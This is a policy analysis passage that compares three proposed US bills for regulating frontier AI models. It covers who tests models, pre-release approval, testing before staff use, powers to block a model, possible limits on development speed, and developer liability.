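*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by December 2026 for regulating the most advanced models. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change for the FRONTIER Act, one of the three, whose first version in July would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

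| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| New stage | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Testing before staff use and again before public release |
| Way to stop a model | Power to block | Refusal of approval, power to block | Safety standards, power to block, emergency orders |
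| Speed limit | No | No | Possible, on abilities or on the resources for developing them |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills requires the limited public release followed by a decision that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring such a decision, and would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. But the regulator would decide before the public had used the model, so it would rely mostly on laboratory evidence, which is much better for assessing whether a model helps people make weapons than whether it damages schooling. An agency that can refuse a licence could presumably also grant one for 1% of users, then review the results before deciding whether to allow a wider release.

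The SAFE AI Act adds testing before a company's own staff use a model, a stage that the economic models leave out. Evaluators could then catch some of the problems that have appeared inside companies before any release.

All three bills give the government power to stop a model, but a stopping rule also needs a condition fixed in advance. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting one, because it would require a model to meet the government's safety standards. Its emergency power covers models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A model that broke into hospitals' computers would probably qualify, but a harm like rofecoxib's, a gradual rise in an already common illness, might never look immediate enough.

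Only the SAFE AI Act could create a speed limit. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, require companies to state limits on how fast their models' abilities or the resources behind them will grow, and to keep to those limits. These limits would apply to development rather than to the number of users, but Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory covers both. If companies choose their own limits, the most optimistic developer will probably choose the loosest one, which is the problem the theory is meant to solve.

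The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give bystanders such as Hugging Face a claim, though it doesn't seem to cover a fraud that the user intended. Liability alone wouldn't restrain a very optimistic developer or one that couldn't pay, but here it would be in addition to the standards and the power to block.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and one of its three sponsors is a Republican. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies could replace their leading models more than once in that time.
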